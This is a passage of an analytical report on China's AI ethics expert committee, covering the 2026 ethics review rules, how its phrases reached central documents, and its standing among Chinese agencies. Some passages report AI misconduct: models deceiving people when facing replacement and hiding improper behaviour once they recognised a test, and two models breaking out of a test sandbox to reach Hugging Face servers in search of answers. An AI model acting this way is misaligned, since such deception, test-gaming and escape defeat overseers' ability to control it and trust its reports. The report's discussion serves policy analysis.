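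A company training a very advanced general model would probably still need an ordinary ethics review, given the possible risks to public order or health. It might also need a review by outside experts, because a chatbot can influence public opinion. But under Article 26, a project can skip the expert review if other rules, including those on generative AI, already require registration or approval and that process covers ethics compliance. MIIT says this reduces the burden on companies. How much scrutiny is lost depends on whether the other process examines the same dangers.

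The exemption is harder to justify for a model that a laboratory uses only internally, perhaps to design its successor. If no other authority checks the ethics of that work, Article 26 does not apply. Even then, outside experts would have to examine the work only if it fitted one of the three descriptions. These do not include self-improvement, which Xue Lan wants to prevent.

*人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, an April 2025 report by the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under MIIT, listed loss of control as one of five ethical risks of AI. But in its explanation of the final measures, the ministry gave the narrower examples of algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

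MIIT and MOST, together with other departments, can revise the list of risky projects to cover future systems without rewriting the measures. For example, they could add models that carry out most of the development of the next model.

### Pilot regions and the July 2026 action plan

The reviews are still at an early stage. In May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot programme, starting in provinces and cities that already have national pilot zones for the AI industry. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for the programme. On 26 August vice minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, as 闫 (2026) reported in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*. Neither announcement gave the number of projects that reviewers had approved or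 stopped.

Meanwhile, MIIT extended its ethics work internationally. An action plan on international AI ethics governance, which The Beijing News calls 《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》, was released on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), MIIT and "relevant parties" provided "joint guidance" for the plan. Xinhua does not identify these parties or the plan's authors, so the committee may have contributed, but there is no evidence that it did.

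The plan uses the United Nations' Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact as its framework. It invites countries to govern AI ethics throughout a system's life, match precautions to the level of risk and develop agile governance, all "in light of their national conditions". The committee had earlier used the ideas of agile governance and ethics throughout a system's life, but by 2026 they were too common to trace to a particular source.

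MIIT promised to work with international organisations, help developing countries build their capacity and encourage developers to share tools for explaining AI, protecting privacy and reducing bias. Xinhua's summary of the plan includes no common safety test, no limit on advanced models and no measure against loss of control. The plan does not extend China's compulsory reviews to other countries, which can decide what to adopt.

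The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and other departments issued a separate plan on AI cooperation and development the same day. AI ethics is one of its eight areas, alongside subjects such as data, computing power and training, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

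## Whether central documents repeat the committee's language

The 2026 rules on ethics reviews, written by ministries, contain a few of the committee's phrases. Some central documents, which have more authority, also contain its wording. These documents come from the Party's Central Committee, the State Council or the top leader, or are issued in the name of the Chinese state. The closest matches are in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for governing AI internationally, which Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023. None of the central documents compared here repeats the committee's request for research on higher-level AI.

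### When a shared phrase is evidence

Officials in many countries write that AI should be safe and fair, so finding those words in both a committee text and a central document is weak evidence of borrowing. A shared phrase is good evidence if it is distinctive enough that two drafters would be unlikely to arrive at it independently, the committee published it before the central document appeared, and no older text, such as a State Council plan, could have been the source for both.

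The comparison has to use the Chinese wording where possible, because translators often give one Chinese phrase several English forms. Applied to five phrases, the conditions give these results:

| Phrase | Distinctive? | Did the committee use it before central bodies? | Earlier common source? | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | Somewhat | No | Yes, the 2017 AI plan and Xi's 2018 speech | From the leadership to the committee |
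| "Auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy" (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖) | Yes | Yes, in 2019 | None known | From the committee upwards |
| "Always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) | Fairly | Yes, in 2021 | None known | Probably from the committee upwards |
| "Agile governance" (敏捷治理) | No | Yes, in 2019 | Yes, the World Economic Forum promoted the idea in 2018 | Unclear |
| Research on the risks of "future higher-level AI" (未来更高级人工智能) | Yes | Yes, in 2019 | Partly, for "potential risks" | No central borrowing found |

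### What the committee took from above

The State Council used "safe, reliable and controllable" in its AI plan of July 2017, and Xi used it at the Politburo's AI session in October 2018. The committee put the same three words in the preamble to its principles in June 2019, so their later appearances in central documents are not evidence of the committee's influence.

The phrase also had a different emphasis at first. In the official summary of the 2018 session, it comes directly after a call to protect the people's interests and national security. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, concludes that over the years senior leaders mainly used it to mean national security and sovereign control over AI. A chip that a foreign government could cut off would be uncontrollable in this sense, even if all the software on it obeyed its users.

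Xi also asked officials in 2018 to strengthen the assessment of the potential risks of AI development (加强人工智能发展的潜在风险研判). Article 8 of the Ethical Norms contains this request word for word, and the last of the 2019 principles has a similar one about "potential risks". Advisers to a Chinese ministry normally write in the leader's vocabulary, and the committee did the same. It added "future higher-level AI" in 2019 but dropped it in 2021, when it returned to Xi's wording.

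### The Initiative of October 2023

AGORA's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is dated 18 October and contains three of the five phrases in a single paragraph. In that paragraph, it proposes a system for testing and rating risks, agile governance, and a quick response. It also asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, ensure that AI always remains under human control, and build technology that is "auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy".

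The four adjectives are the ones the committee chose in 2019, in the same order. Four terms can be ordered in 24 ways, so a drafter who happened to choose the same four could easily have arranged them differently. The slightly earlier Beijing AI Principles contain a similar series ("traceable, auditable and accountable"), but it differs in length and content.

By 2021 the committee's list had grown from four items to six. The Initiative puts the older list of four next to the control phrase from 2021. This wording may come from both of the committee's texts, or from another document that had already combined them.

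Other passages match the 2019 principles at least as closely:

| Governance Principles, 2019 | Initiative, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Principle I: "with the goal of increasing the common well-being of humanity" (以增进人类共同福祉为目标) | Identical |
| Principle I: "on the premise of safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights" (以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提) | Identical |
| Principle II: no bias in data acquisition, algorithm design, technology development, product development and application (数据获取、算法设计、技术开发、产品研发和应用) | The same five stages in the same order, with a different word for "and" |
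| Principle VII: an international AI governance framework, standards and norms "with broad consensus" (具有广泛共识) | The same phrase without "international" |
| Principle VIII: AI should always develop "in a direction beneficial to humankind" (有利于人类) | "Beneficial to the progress of human civilisation" (有利于人类文明进步) |

So many matches in such a short document are hard to explain unless someone drafting it had the committee's principles at hand. Any single match could be routine official wording. The stages of product development, for example, have a natural order.

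This supports Sheehan's 2026 view that principles from the expert committees of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had continued to influence the language of major documents, including the Initiative. In his 2024 article, he had already traced the clause on human control to the Ethical Norms. In his view, the Initiative turned an idea from one ministry's soft law into a principle that the top leadership endorsed. He also mentions a possible channel. A few weeks after Xi introduced the Initiative, China sent MOST vice minister Wu Zhaohui to the AI Safety Summit in Britain, so the ministry was involved in AI diplomacy at the time. There is no public account of who drafted the Initiative, and an official could have copied the principles from the ministry's website without consulting any committee member.

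Xi's Initiative makes the committee's wording firmer in two ways. It drops the word "gradually", and it makes developers responsible for making systems auditable and traceable, a task the committee had assigned to nobody. But it omits the rights to decline, leave or suspend an AI service that surrounded the control phrase in the committee's 2021 norms.

Much of the rest of the document has little to do with the committee. The drafters object to countries that use AI to manipulate public opinion abroad, form exclusive blocs or cut others off from AI supply chains. The committee seems to have supplied much of the document's ethical vocabulary but not its political purpose.

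The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) keeps the end of the committee's sentence on higher-level AI, which says that AI should benefit humankind, but leaves out the request for research. This omission is the clearest sign of what the drafters did not want. The Initiative does ask countries to follow technical developments closely and assess risks, and its official English version describes the risks of AI as "unpredictable". Research on future systems would fit these passages, but they don't require it.

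The Initiative remains China's official position. China's 2025 contribution to a United Nations commission on science and technology reproduces it under its original title. Chinese diplomats therefore still circulate phrases that an advisory committee wrote in 2019, although they attribute the phrases to Xi.

### What later central documents kept

The next three central documents contain less of the committee's language:

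| Phrase | Initiative, October 2023 | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 (official English text) | Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, reliable and controllable | Yes, with fairness added | No | Yes, with fairness added | Yes |
| The four adjectives | Yes | No | No, only traceability | No |
| Always under human control | Yes | No | No | Yes |
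| Agile governance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Research on higher-level AI | No | No | No | No |

The Third Plenum was a Central Committee meeting that set economic and social policy for the following years. Its decision has one short clause on AI *anquan*, which the official translators translated as a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan prefers a more direct translation, in which the Party wants a system for supervising and regulating AI safety.

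The clause appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, while the control of AI-generated content comes in a separate section. He infers from this placement that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. The official commentaries varied. One explained the clause by citing risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in People's Daily came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers, calling for work on the controllability of general-purpose large models.

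This clause uses none of the expert committee's phrases, yet it commits the Party to more than the Initiative does, because a supervision system needs officials and rules. Tracing phrases is a poor way to judge a document like this, since the Central Committee may have acted on the expert committee members' advice but put it in its own words, or it may have got the idea from someone else.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, July 2025) raises the same difficulty. In the official English version, the section on safety covers risk assessment, testing, information sharing and emergency response, but it does not contain the sentence about human control. Another section proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, and in October 2026 Xue Lan made this proposal the main part of his advice on safety cooperation.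 The wording alone does not show whether he suggested it to the drafters in 2025 or was developing a state proposal that he found sensible.

Xi used the control phrase again in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The bilingual text of his speech calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) points out that the State Council had already called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in its guidelines on spreading AI through the economy. Xi's sentence therefore combines the State Council's measures with a goal that the committee had formulated five years earlier.

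In Chinese, Xi asked how governance can keep up (治理如何跟上), using neither Xue's term "adaptive governance" nor "agile governance". The official English translation has him asking how to meet ethical challenges "through adaptive governance", which might also lead an English reader to think that he had adopted the committee's theory of regulation.

After this speech, the control phrase is no longer useful for measuring the committee's influence, because anyone who writes it may be quoting Xi. Even Xue does so in his October article. In a passage praising Xi's speech, he presents human control of AI as something China has consistently advocated, and he does not mention his own committee's earlier use of the phrase.

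### From keeping control to losing it

The committee wanted people always to control AI, but it never described how they might lose that control, which later official texts do. The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, appears in neither the Governance Principles nor the Ethical Norms.

The most detailed treatment is in a technical document rather than a central one, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published it: the standards committee TC260 and CNCERT, which coordinates responses to cyberattacks. One of its principles covers agile governance, and another covers trustworthy use and preventing loss of control (防范失控). Sheehan calls it an expansive classification of risks with a significant focus on extreme ones, and contrasts this with the CAC's earlier work, which dealt mainly with politically sensitive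 content. TC260 now uses the classification to plan new technical standards, so a listed risk can eventually become a test that a company has to run. The expert committee's clause on higher-level AI did not lead to any such standards.

Xi used the same expression, 防范失控, in his Shanghai speech. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's forum on the speech that Xi had already mentioned loss of control at a Politburo session in January, though he was speaking about future technologies in general.

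Xi also distinguished between inherent (内生) and secondary (衍生) risks of AI. Inherent risks arise in the system itself, for example when a model learns a goal its developers did not intend, while secondary risks come from the system's effects on the world, such as job losses. Arcesati thinks the distinction could indicate concern about flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that Xi made safety the second of his four points, whereas leaders used to put it near the end of their remarks on AI, often in one catch-all sentence. Lu connects the change to the progress of Chinese models, because officials could regard the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote while Chinese models lagged behind.

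Central media had meanwhile begun to explain the danger to a wider audience. In the People's Daily interview of January 2026, committee member Zeng Yi said that current language models had deceived people when facing replacement and had hidden improper behaviour when they recognised a test. He argued that if models short of superintelligence already do this, people have more reason to worry about a superintelligent one. He named failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks, because even a small difference between a highly capable system's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. Although the newspaper published these views, they were his own, and no central document has adopted his terms.

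A week after Xi's speech, the website of Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan on an incident in the United States. During a test of hacking skills, two OpenAI models had broken out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of the examination hall and rummages through the teacher's desk. He explained that a system can be dangerous without malice, because it can combine hundreds of small, individually harmless steps into a course of action that its designers never imagined.

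Zhong treated the matter as unsettled, citing both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control and Yann LeCun's objection that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. But he concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real. He blamed the incident partly on America's light regulation and rejected the idea that countries should stop developing AI. His recommendations open with Xi's sentence on human control and end with a call to oppose overstretching national security in AI.

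### The Qiushi essay on human survival

The strongest statement appeared in Qiushi itself on 16 November 2026. The essay, signed Qing Yuan (青原), is mostly about the obstacles to governing AI internationally. One paragraph lists dangers that cross borders: forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could turn a misjudgement into a war. The essay calls it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect. According to the essay, this could even create risks that threaten human survival.

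Compared with the committee's texts, this adds a mechanism (goals that diverge as AI becomes more capable), a claim about present evidence, and the highest possible stakes. It resembles a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and others, which also links an intelligence explosion to disaster. However, the argument is familiar to AI researchers worldwide, so the author could have found it in many places, and it fails the test of distinctiveness.

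Of the texts compared here, the essay also contains the closest equivalent to the committee's "higher-level AI." Qing Yuan writes that "high-order autonomous agents" (高阶自主智能体) have begun to show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional assessment methods can hardly predict the limits of their abilities. The Chinese wording differs from the committee's in 2019, and Qing Yuan is describing systems that he or she believes already exist, whereas the committee wanted research on systems that did not exist yet.

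In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives two reasons for caution. First, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Second, the Chinese term 智能爆发 can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, such as a period of rapid progress, rather than machines designing ever better machines. The second reason seems weaker, because the essay uses the term in the same sentence as divergent goals and a threat to survival, which a boom in the AI industry alone would be unlikely to cause.

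The proposed remedies are milder than the warning. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross but does not specify any, and wants to leave companies reasonable room to experiment. Qing Yuan recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Xue had argued nearly the opposite in October, when he wanted the new World AI Cooperation Organization to begin with dangers such as loss of control. If governments follow Qing Yuan's sequence, they will be late to address the danger to human survival.

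On 27 November Qiushi's website ran a shorter version of the essay that left out the section on remedies but kept the full warning about human survival, so the editors evidently did not consider the warning a mistake.

### Attention and belief

When a phrase passes from an advisory committee into a leader's speech, several officials have usually read it and decided to keep it. This is reasonable evidence of attention but much weaker evidence of what those officials believe, because people with quite different worries could approve the same sentence. One may fear that a model will resist being switched off, another may want the Party to keep control of what chatbots write, and a third may want China to look responsible abroad.

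Arcesati makes a similar point about "controllability", which in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds it unclear whether the leaders are worried about alignment in the sense safety researchers use. In her account, an essay in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi's speech suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

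Other authoritative texts from 2026 discourage fear of superintelligence. In June the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript published an essay by Yang Jianlei, who described AI as a tool with no consciousness or moral responsibility. He listed panic about machines replacing people among the misconceptions that could lead China into strategic errors. The journal invited him and two other experts and offered their views for reference, so his essay, like Zeng's interview, is not a statement of policy.

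A serving minister's opinion carries more weight. In September, after researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned that AI could escape human control and cause extinction, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six principal risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. In a Straits Times opinion column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that China dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering". She thinks Beijing is more immediately afraid that people will use AI to tear society apart. But a news report in the same paper, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), says Chinese policymakers have prepared for some of the risks the Americans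 raised.

The two reports can be reconciled, because a government can take loss of control seriously and still refuse to slow down, particularly if it suspects that a pause would preserve its rival's lead. Sheehan quotes an old Party saying that is popular in Chinese AI policy circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who accepts it would respond to a warning about dangerous models with both more safety research and faster development. Beijing's refusal to slow down therefore does not prove that its leaders are insincere about human control.

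Better evidence of belief would be a measure that requires a sacrifice and makes sense only if loss of control is a real possibility. For example, the government could require companies to test whether a model resists being shut down, and delay the release of any model that fails. Lu judged in July that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrated on the safety of applications. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs. China's record of the meeting is short and gives little further detail.

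## How much standing the committee has among China's AI authorities

A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also requires tests before release. The company needs nothing from the committee, so the committee's standing depends on whether the officials who have real powers listen to it.

### How an expert's idea becomes a rule

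Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Real-world events, such as a new technology or a scandal, create a problem. Economic and social conditions limit the possible answers.
2. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology determine what officials regard as a problem and which solutions are out of bounds.
3. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, scientists, journalists and companies argue about what to do.
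4. Ministries and Party bodies turn some of the proposals into drafts and compete to get their own version adopted.

A proposal can move back and forth between the layers several times, as happened with the rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what people see online. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, attributes the rules' origin to the Party's worries about Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm picked stories for each reader and so weakened the Party's control over the news. In 2020, while officials were considering what to do, a magazine article drawing on research by Chinese sociologists described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into dangerous schedules, and it caused an outcry. Within a year, the planned rules on online content also protected workers whose hours are set by an algorithm.

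Companies can shape rules in the same way. Officials were worried about deepfakes, but Tencent popularised a milder term, "deep synthesis", and the CAC used it in the title of the rules.

Outsiders can therefore change a Chinese regulation without a seat on any official committee, at least when the leaders have left the details open. The expert committee belongs mainly to the third layer, although it has a ministry's backing. In that layer, Sheehan considers the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, particularly influential. He also picks out Xue Lan and Xue's institute at Tsinghua University. He lists the committee's two texts among China's notable documents on AI governance, but does not name the committee among the influential participants in the debate.

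Sheehan developed this model from rules made between 2021 and 2023, when Xi set a general direction and left the details to others. Xi himself has since spoken about loss of control, so the second layer may now matter more for AI safety than it did for delivery schedules.

### Who signs the rules

The signatures on a Chinese regulation show which bodies have a formal share in it. The CAC came first on all of the early AI rules:

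| Date | Text | Issuing bodies | Did MOST sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | General guidance on governing algorithms | CAC and eight others | Yes |
| December 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator | No |
| November 2022 | Rules on deep synthesis | CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security | No |
| July 2023 | Interim measures for generative AI | CAC, NDRC and five others | Yes |

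MOST signed the guidance of September 2021, which came out eight days before the committee's Ethical Norms. It did not sign the binding rules that the CAC and its partners issued three months later, probably more because of the rules' subject than because of MOST's rank. The rules covered online content, and MOST deals mostly with research and development. MOST signed the later rules on generative AI, where regulators also wanted to control how companies train models.

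The CAC usually writes the first draft alone, though it often consults experts from think tanks linked to MIIT or MOST. It then brings in other ministries as signatories to win their support and help with enforcement. An idea from the committee could therefore enter a CAC draft without the list of signatories showing it. The CAC also has technical advisers with closer ties to it, including the standards committee TC260, which recently set up a working group on AI safety and security.

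The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has a less visible role. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this. He has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group on this, but could not confirm it. The public evidence is that since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of important AI rules, and that it leads the State Council's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy.

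The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI, and bodies under it write standards and test and certify products. MOST funds major national research projects and advises the leadership on where science is going.

This division leaves a gap in handling the dangers that most concern Xue. If a Chinese laboratory found that its new model resisted being shut down, the CAC could refuse to register a public version, MIIT could write a technical standard, and MOST could fund research on the problem. But *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), an Asia Society briefing on talks between China and the United States, finds that no Chinese body combines specialist knowledge of the risks of frontier models with authority over all the fields those risks affect. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Washington.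 The gap gives officials a reason to consult people like the committee's members, but it also means they cannot count on any one agency to carry out their advice.

### The 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023 the Party announced that it was reviving the Central Science and Technology Commission, a group of senior leaders that decides science policy, and that MOST would serve as its office. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, became the commission's chair. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, became director of its office. The CAC likewise doubles as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission.

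MOST gave up some lesser duties, such as agricultural science. It now concentrates on strategy, reform of the research system, and technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers. People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is supposed to be "the OSTP of China". The OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president. Sheehan is unsure how close the parallel is, because MOST is more directly involved in distributing research money.

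In 2023 Sheehan expected the change to strengthen MOST's role in AI governance. By 2026 he described its role in domestic AI regulation as largely indirect, but considered the ministry an important channel to the leadership on the long-term course of AI. MOST seems to have lost influence over rules for companies but is now better placed to advise top leaders.

In principle, the committee's new position gives it a route to the top leadership. Members could pass a warning about higher-level AI to Yin, and Yin could pass it to Ding, who sits with Xi on the Standing Committee. No public evidence shows that a warning has taken this route. The science commission also focuses mostly on building technology, through national programmes on AI, chips and data infrastructure.

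Warnings of danger probably reach the top leaders faster through the CAC than through MOST. Asia Society says that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and perhaps his closest confidant, oversees the CAC through the cyberspace commission. It expects threat assessments from the CAC and related security channels to reach the top leaders quickly. If so, an adviser who wanted Xi to hear about a model escaping control might do better to persuade the CAC than MOST.

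### What the committee has done since 2021

The Ethical Norms of September 2021 are the committee's most recent text in the main English-language accounts of Chinese AI policy. Neither Sheehan's 2026 survey of the bureaucracy nor the Asia Society briefing attributes any later work to it. It is unclear whether the committee still meets. It could still be advising its ministry without announcing it, by commenting on drafts, answering officials' questions or sending private memos.

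The evidence that the committee still exists is that sources describe people as serving on it. In June 2026 Asia Society described Xue as its current chair, and his undated Tsinghua University profile does too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that Xue "was" the chair but that Zeng Yi "sits" on the committee, citing a Chinese article from March 2025 for Zeng. The past tense may refer only to Xue's role when the norms came out.

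Members' titles are weak evidence that the committee is active, since a university can leave an honorary post on a web page for years. A dated notice of a meeting, a new member or a draft with the committee's name on it would be much stronger evidence.

Whatever the committee itself has done, its chair has been active in other capacities. He signed the warnings with foreign scientists, and Singer and colleagues credit him as lead drafter of a 2024 paper in which several Chinese institutions described AI safety as a global public good.

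### Xue's other routes to officials

Xue has at least four ways to reach officials without going through the committee. He is a counsellor of the State Council and sits on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's main organisation of scientists. He also leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions.

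The institute is probably the most useful of these for foreign policy. China's foreign ministry represents the country in talks on AI but has little technical knowledge. Asia Society reports that the ministry relies heavily on outside experts, including those at Xue's institute, where the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying is honorary dean. But the ministry lacks the rank and budget to direct the NDRC, the CAC or MIIT, so advice that shapes China's position abroad may have little effect on Chinese companies.

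According to a note in the same briefing, the institute's web pages describe it as supporting the committee. So when Tsinghua researchers send a proposal to an official, it may be impossible to tell whether the proposal comes from the institute, the committee or Xue himself.

Xue would probably keep most of his present influence if MOST dissolved the committee. He could still advise the State Council, run his institute and speak for China's safety researchers abroad. He would lose the national title of chair, which may have helped him get some of these positions, and the chance to publish a text that a ministry had commissioned.

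### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models, and other governments soon followed. China did not join the international network these governments formed. Sheehan was told that foreign policy experts had advised China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation, and that parts of the Chinese bureaucracy then competed to run it. The result was CnAISDA, which appeared in Paris in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit.

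CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks under MIIT. CnAISDA's contact address is at Tsinghua.

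Four of the committee's seven founding members have ties to CnAISDA. Xue, Zeng and Zhou Bowen are among the leaders listed on its website, and Huang Tiejun is connected through BAAI, which he chairs.

CnAISDA has also been more explicit about extreme risks than the committee has been. A document from its launch calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The committee asked for an early warning mechanism in 2021, but for AI risks in general.

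AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary published after the July 2025 Shanghai AI conference, found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. The British institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. CnAISDA does not test models, although several of its members do. At the Shanghai conference, AI companies repeated their safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, one of the 17 companies that had signed the original version in December 2024, was not among them.

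An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, and Sheehan and others have heard privately that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC. If that is right, the body that now speaks for China on catastrophic risk includes several of MOST's advisers but belongs to another agency. Singer and colleagues think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a seat in international discussions, and that the experts involved are sincerely worried.

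### Other voices

China's leaders and ministries have many other sources of advice on AI. CAICT works closely with the CAC as well as with its own ministry. Individual scholars matter too. Sheehan names the lawyer Zhang Linghan and the sociologist Sun Ping, neither of whom was a founding member of the committee.

Senior leaders also hear from foreigners about AI. On 13 October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang discussed its development and governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, chaired by Apple's Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). The board exists to improve the school, and such meetings are partly diplomacy. Still, the committee has no special claim on the attention of Ding, who supervises its ministry.

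### Who speaks for China to the United States

The talks with the United States show unusually clearly which officials Beijing trusts with AI. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side at the first round, in Geneva in May 2024. China's record of the meeting listed MOST next, ahead of the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society noted in June 2026 that this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

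The current talks began with the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where the US and China agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). This time economic officials took charge. Vice premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation that met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a briefing covered in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

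He Lifeng ran the NDRC before he became vice premier, and a protégé of his runs it now. Choosing the economic channel therefore puts AI under someone with close ties to the NDRC, not to MOST. Sheehan had expected He Lifeng to be Bessent's counterpart. Sheehan had also suggested MOST as the best partner for a conversation about AI's scientific future and long-term effects, the subject of the committee's 2019 clause on higher-level AI.

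Xinhua's report of the New York talks names only He on the Chinese side. MOST officials or committee members may have attended or helped prepare the papers. Asia Society wrote in June that it would watch for Zeng's inclusion in the Chinese team as a sign of how Beijing would approach the talks, but Xinhua's report mentions neither him nor Xue.

Six days later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xue's article on mutual notification came out almost two weeks after that, so it is not evidence that the governments got the idea from him. He may have suggested something similar in private before the summit, but there is no public record of it.

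Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He called the talks a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, but the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting uses "artificial intelligence". The talks are therefore not evidence that Beijing has adopted Zeng's concern about machines far more capable than people.

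At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The committee had set the same goal in 2021, but the officials who will have to decide what it means in practice mostly work for agencies other than MOST.

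### The case for slight influence

The committee seems to have little standing. It has no powers, and its name has not appeared on anything from the past five years. Its parent ministry, MOST, did not sign China's first two binding sets of AI rules, and since then the most important decisions have moved towards the CAC and the NDRC. MOST passed the lead on ethics reviews to MIIT, and economic officials lead the talks with Washington.

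An advisory body can influence rules without signing them. The sociologists who studied delivery workers signed nothing, yet their research changed the rules, and Sheehan could trace it from a magazine article to particular provisions. But nobody has traced a binding duty for AI companies back to the committee in the same way.

A defender could also say that the committee did its main work early, when China had no AI rules and officials needed a vocabulary. That would explain both the lack of later texts and the continued use of its phrases, but it would also mean that the committee's influence is largely in the past.

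### The case for substantial influence

There is also a case that the expert committee has considerable standing. Several of its phrases reappear in the leadership's own documents, and MOST now serves a commission under a member of the Standing Committee. The expert committee's best-known members advise the cabinet, test models, brief the United Nations and represent China abroad, and few advisory groups of seven people have comparable connections.

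Regulators also need technical help. Sheehan cites a report that CAC officials showed so little technical understanding in their first meetings with companies about algorithms that the companies had to explain them through metaphors. Experts who can help laboratories and ministries understand each other are valuable in such a system, even without formal authority.

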